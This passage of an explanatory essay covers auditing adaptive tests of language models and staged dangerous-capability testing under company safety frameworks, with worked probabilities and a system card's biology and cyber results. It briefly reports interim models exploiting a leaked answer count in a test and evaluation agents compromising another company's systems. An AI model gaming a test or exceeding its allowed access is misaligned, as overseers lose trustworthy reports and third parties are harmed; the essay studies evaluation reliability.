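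A low coefficient, like a negative correlation with the total score, can mean that an item is faulty or that it is sound but strong models fail it, so someone should read the flagged items before deleting them. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method may flag too many items if a test measures several distinct abilities, and recommend applying it to one topic at a time.

Checking the order between two items requires data from models that answered both. If 100 models each answer 30 items drawn at random from 1,000, more than 90% of item pairs will have no model that answered both. Adaptive tests concentrate on certain items, so some pairs would be answered together more often than this. But a very easy item and a very hard one would be answered together less often, and those pairs show most clearly whether the order holds.

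### Auditing inferred credit

The most direct way to find false credit is to test some of the skills the tester only inferred. ALEKS does this by asking each student one extra question and combining the results from many students. An evaluator can ask a single language model as many extra questions as the budget allows.

If 5 per cent of a model's inferred credits are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong credit, because 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.95. If 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The sample should be random, not limited to the credits with the lowest probabilities, because a false credit can have a high probability, as in the worked example, where it was 0.98.

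These figures assume that each check settles whether the model has the skill, which one question can't do. With a slip rate of 0.1, a model that has all 59 skills will still fail about six of the questions, and a model with 5 per cent false credits will fail about eight. It would take roughly 700 single questions to distinguish the two cases reliably.

A better plan is to follow each failure with two new questions on the same skill, and to count the credit as wrong only if the model fails all three. A model that has the skill will fail all three one time in a thousand. Because a model that lacks the skill will fail all three only 73 per cent of the time, the evaluator has to sample 81 credits instead of 59 to keep the 95 per cent chance of catching an error. The audit takes about 100 questions, and if every credit is correct, the chance of a false alarm is about 8 per cent.

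When an audit finds a false credit, the evaluator should test every other skill credited through the same arrow. A clean audit supports a claim about the overall error rate, but any credit outside the sample could still be false, so the evaluator should directly test any skill that matters a great deal. The same sampling works for skills that the tester ruled out.

### Leaving room for forbidden states

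An evaluator who isn't sure of the graph can give the forbidden states a small share of the prior instead of none. If the eight allowed states in the sales-table example share 0.9 and the 24 forbidden ones share 0.1, each allowed state starts out 27 times as likely as each forbidden one.

The model in state {b, c, d} now answers one question on each skill as its true state predicts. The false profile {a, b, c, d} still leads, at 0.53, with the true state second at 0.18. After a second failure on arithmetic, the true state leads with 0.43, and its nearest rivals have 0.14 each. The same six answers give very different verdicts under the strict graph:

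| Probability of | Strict graph | A tenth of the prior on forbidden states | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.18 | no |
| b: reading a table | 0.95 | 0.92 | yes |
| c: percentages | 0.52 | 0.78 | yes |
| d: percentage change | 0.47 | 0.76 | yes |
| e: growth over several rows | 0.05 | 0.08 | no |

Further failures on arithmetic no longer count heavily against percentages, because the tester has a state that explains both results.

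But the new prior helps only if the tester asks about arithmetic. The half-split rule still selects c, d and e, and the test still stops after the same three answers, with arithmetic at 0.92 instead of 0.98. An evaluator needs to combine the looser prior with an audit or a requirement to ask at least one question on each important skill.

Spreading the tenth evenly also stops working in large domains. The ALEKS placement test has 314 topics, which form about 10<sup>94</sup> subsets, of which about 10<sup>23</sup> are allowed states. Each forbidden state would start with such a low probability that, at error rates of 0.1, it would need about 75 more answers in its favour than an allowed state to catch up. Reserving the tenth for states that differ from an allowed state by one skill is more sensible. There are at most 314 times as many of these as there are allowed states, so one of them could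 catch up with about four answers. The test still could not identify the state of a model with several unrelated violations.

The size of the share should come from data, such as how often earlier models broke the order when they answered every item. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (Braeken and van Laar, 2025) does something similar for ability scales. It adds a separate component for unusual patterns and estimates it together with the rest of the model. Otherwise, if the calibration data include test-takers who don't fit, the fitted curves partly adapt to them, which makes misfit harder to see.

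### Changing the graph, or doing without it

If several models can do percentages but not arithmetic, the evaluator can delete the arrow from arithmetic to percentages. In the sales-table graph, this raises the number of allowed states from 8 to 12 and the minimum number of questions from 3 to 4, even for models that follow the order. It also removes the implied links from arithmetic to d and e. If growth over several rows does require arithmetic, the evaluator should add a direct arrow from arithmetic to it, which leaves 11 states.

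Before deleting an arrow, the evaluator should find out why models break it. A model may have run a program to answer the percentage questions, in which case the graph needs an alternative route. Or the percentage questions may need only a small part of what the arithmetic questions test, in which case the evaluator should split the arithmetic skill. If the cause isn't clear, wrongly deleting an arrow is usually safer than wrongly keeping one. Doignon and Falmagne report that the first version of an ALEKS structure, built from experts' answers about single failures, works well enough for schools and colleges despite a possibly very large number of false states. They suggest this is because each false state is close to a true one.

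Re-estimating the whole graph for a new generation of models takes much more data. If 5 per cent of new models with a later skill lack the earlier one, the evaluator needs 59 unrelated models with the later skill for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one exception, and a new generation rarely includes that many. The evaluator also needs the models' raw answers, because every reported profile obeys the old graph and a graph learned from those profiles would confirm it. The ALEKS method of refining a structure with assessment data assumes that the first version includes all the true states and only removes states, so it cannot restore {b, c, d}.

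The last option is to drop the order and test each skill separately. A tester who starts with equal probabilities for all 32 subsets and asks two questions on each of the five skills would be 94 per cent sure of the true state, {b, c, d}, if every answer matched what that state predicts. With the graph, the same ten answers made the tester 96 per cent sure of the wrong profile. Two questions on each of the 314 placement topics would come to 628, more than a student could be expected to sit through. A language model can answer that many short questions, so a prerequisite graph saves little unless each item takes a lot of time or money, such as a task that takes an agent hours to attempt or an expert hours to grade.

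## Skipping hard safety tests after an easy one is failed

Tests for dangerous capabilities often take a lot of work. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or can break into a well-defended computer system by itself, may take laboratory studies or days of expert supervision. Developers can save much of this effort through *staged testing*, in which a model takes a quick test first and the more demanding one only if it passes.

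Failing an easy test rules out a dangerous skill only if passing that test is a prerequisite for the skill, meaning that every model with the skill can pass it. If this holds, evaluators can skip the hard test for any model that fails the easy one.

In safety testing, wrongly inferring that a model has a dangerous skill mostly leads to unnecessary precautions, which people notice. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that new safeguards may sometimes pause legitimate work. But if testers wrongly rule out a skill, the danger goes untested, and the developer may learn of it only when someone uses the skill.

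### Stages in company safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

Every model the framework covers first takes automated tests. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level. More expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model, can follow. If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action, or may still ask for a deep dive.

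The framework also treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but it makes ruling out a skill difficult, because a lower bound can't show that a model lacks the skill. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but OpenAI still used its levels and indicative thresholds in September.

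Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes close to stating the prerequisite. It defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm in the ways Google has foreseen. Google accepts the risk from a model below these levels because such a model should lack the capabilities those scenarios require. This argument depends on the list of scenarios being complete, since a model might cause the same harm in an unforeseen way that requires different capabilities.

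Google normally gives a new frontier model a full assessment before its first external release. To decide whether a later version needs another, it looks at general benchmark results and other characteristics, and may run light versions of its "early warning" tests. General benchmarks are a weak guide here, because a total score can hide the gain or loss of a single skill.

Google also sets *alert thresholds*, which a model should cross if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses one but still seems far from the critical level, Google may adjust the threshold. This safety margin works well if models improve on the warning tests before they acquire the dangerous skill, but it gives little protection against a model that acquires the skill while still doing badly on those tests.

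Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to set out a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one, then a decision about capability. The version in force since July 2026 instead has sections on risk reports and their external review. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with low-cost preliminary tests. Testing in stages is easiest to defend for these developers, because few of their models are likely to have the dangerous skill.

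### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose that 30 per cent of models have a dangerous skill, and that 90 per cent of the models without it fail the cheap test. If π is the share of models with the skill, m is the share of those capable models that fail the cheap test, and s is the share of the other models that fail it, then

P(skill | failed) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)s)

In people, the cheap test might be a near-perfect prerequisite, with m at 2 per cent. Jagged abilities might raise it to 15 per cent. For 1,000 invented models, 300 of them capable, the results are:

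| | Capable models fail 2% of the time | Capable models fail 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that fail the cheap test | 6 | 45 |
| Other models that fail it | 630 | 630 |
| Chance that a failing model has the skill | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Models that go on to the full test | 364 | 325 |

With the jagged models, staging appears to save more money, because 39 more models skip the full test. All 39 have the dangerous skill.

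The remaining risk also grows as the skill becomes more common. With m at 15 per cent, a model that fails the easy test still has a 0.2 per cent chance of having the skill if only 1 per cent of models have it, but a 20 per cent chance if 60 per cent do. A failure on the easy test may therefore be reassuring for one generation of models but not for the next, even if the test works just as well.

Whether 6.7 per cent is acceptable depends on the harm. Suppose a full test costs $1 million and always reveals the skill in time to prevent any damage. Testing all 675 failing models would cost $675 million and find 45 capable ones, or $15 million per capable model found. That is worth paying if a missed model has more than a 0.015 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. (Under OpenAI's framework, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage is severe harm.) At a failure rate of 2 per cent,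 the break-even chance is about 0.1 per cent.

Nobody knows m, the share of capable models that fail the easy test, for a skill that no model has yet acquired. Estimating it requires models that have the dangerous skill. Even to rule out a rate of 15 per cent or more (at 95 per cent confidence), a developer would need 19 unrelated capable models that all passed the easy test. When the first model acquires the skill, there are no earlier capable models to test, so the developer has to rely on how often the skills occur together in human experts.

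### Astra's uneven results in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level in biology, which covers helping novices create known threats. All four involve solving problems in laboratory work. Some thresholds are based on the score that the top fifth of experts reached.

| Subject of the test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as right |
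|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

Astra failed the test on published protocols but passed the one on unpublished protocols. The experts' thresholds suggest that the published protocols were easier, at 54 per cent compared with 36.4 per cent for the unpublished ones, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different experts and different kinds of error. A developer who required a model to pass the published-protocol test before running the others would have skipped them. OpenAI ran all four tests and treated Astra as High as a precaution because three of the scores were above their thresholds.

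This shows that the verdict can depend on which cheap test comes first, but it doesn't prove that stopping would have missed a dangerous model. OpenAI notes that laboratory studies of how much Astra helps people might still change the conclusion, and that two of the three tests Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative.

Refusals can also cause a false rule-out. On the 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored below the threshold until OpenAI counted its 16 refusals as correct answers. Safety training had apparently made the model look less capable. Astra might have answered some of those 16 questions wrongly, so the adjusted score is an upper bound, which is the right kind of score for ruling out a capability.

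For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of prediction in biological design. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. One of the tests is on how small changes affect a human protein. OpenAI says in the system card that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so it believes a low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities.

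A model that had to design a new threat would plausibly need skill at predicting the effects of new designs. But a model can also reach the Critical level by producing a known threat from start to finish without human intervention, and it is less clear why that would require the same skill. The thresholds are also provisional. OpenAI calls three of them difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's nearest miss was a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

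Failing a test can mean little. On one test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored 0 per cent, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6 per cent. The test was also flawed because a variable's name revealed the number of right answers, and some interim versions of the model detected this.

### When cheap tests could not rule out a cyber threat

Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI acted before it was sure of this. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, says that preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule the level out. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

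In ExploitBench, one of the automated tests, models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, possibly because some of the flaws were in its training data. In staged testing, an inflated score like this does little harm, since it only leads to a full test that might not have been necessary. OpenAI then built a version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

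The costly stage tested the dangerous skill directly. According to the OpenAI system card, experts watched Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system in a lab, without giving it any ideas. It broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and the official version after 12 more. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anyone who had only these results might have placed Astra below Critical. They don't contradict the other results, because the two sets of tests may have differed in targets, time and set-up. But a single success on a hardened target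 in the other tests was enough to establish the skill, despite the failures in Irregular's.

OpenAI had more direct evidence than a failed preliminary test for rating the previous generation below Critical. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out complete attacks without human help. Because the model failed at the dangerous task itself, the rating does not rely on the assumption that an easier task is a prerequisite for it, though it still depends on the prompts, tools and budget used in testing.

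The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra. Judging by their titles, the sections on the institute's work in OpenAI's system card cover alignment and how well people can monitor the model, rather than stages in testing for dangerous skills.

### The case for staging, and ways to make it safer

Developers have good reasons not to run every test on every model. OpenAI says that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests can keep up with this pace. Experts' time is also limited, so fully testing a model that almost certainly lacks a skill may delay testing one that might have it.

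The tests can themselves be hazardous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Running fewer such tests reduces the chance of an accident, although the danger is greatest with the models that most need testing.

A developer can miss fewer capable models, and still avoid most of the full tests that a single easy test would avoid, by giving several easy tests and running the full test if the model passes any of them. In the invented example, where 15 per cent of capable models fail each easy test, one easy test misses 45 of the 300 capable models. If results on different tests are independent, two tests miss 7 and three miss 1. The number of full tests rises from 325 with one easy test to 426 with two and 489 with three, which is still less than half the number needed to test every model.

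This works only if the easy tests differ from each other. If 10 per cent of the 300 capable models refuse all biology questions, any number of biology quizzes will miss at least those 30. A written quiz, a task with tools and a test of a version of the model without refusal training are less likely to all miss the same model. OpenAI used such a version for its Critical biology tests.

Lowering the pass mark helps when capable models fail narrowly. Astra's adjusted score on published protocols was about nine points short, so it would have passed if the mark had been 45 per cent. Suppose a lower mark in the invented example cuts the failure rate of capable models from 15 to 5 per cent, but raises the pass rate of incapable models from 10 to 30 per cent. The chance that a failing model has the skill falls from 6.7 to 3 per cent, but the number of full tests rises from 325 to 495.

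Occasionally running the full tests after a failure checks the assumption, as an audit checks inferred credit, but developers have too few models to learn much from these checks quickly. If ten unrelated models fail the easy test and full tests find the skill in none of them, the share of such models that have the skill could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A single positive result is much more informative, because it proves that a model can have the skill despite failing the easy test.

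Full tests can also find problems that nobody was looking for. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability since earlier models, with no distinct step up. A developer who retested only after a clear rise in capability might have skipped the assessment. Yet an early variant, tested without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused a type of dangerous request that earlier models had refused. This was a gap in safeguards rather than a new skill, and variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio found the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test.

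Evaluators also need to renew rule-outs for new versions of a model. In September, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Eleven weeks later, it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

Where the possible harm is greatest, it is safest to test the dangerous skill directly, whatever the easier tests show. This is possible in cybersecurity, where experts can attack real software in isolation and report the flaws to its makers. In biology, a direct test of the worst capabilities could create the danger it is meant to measure, so developers have to use harmless proxy tests. A model that fails a proxy may still have the dangerous skill, and the developer can't run a full test to find out. But it can keep safeguards in place when proxy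 results are inconclusive, as OpenAI did in August while its cyber results were uncertain.
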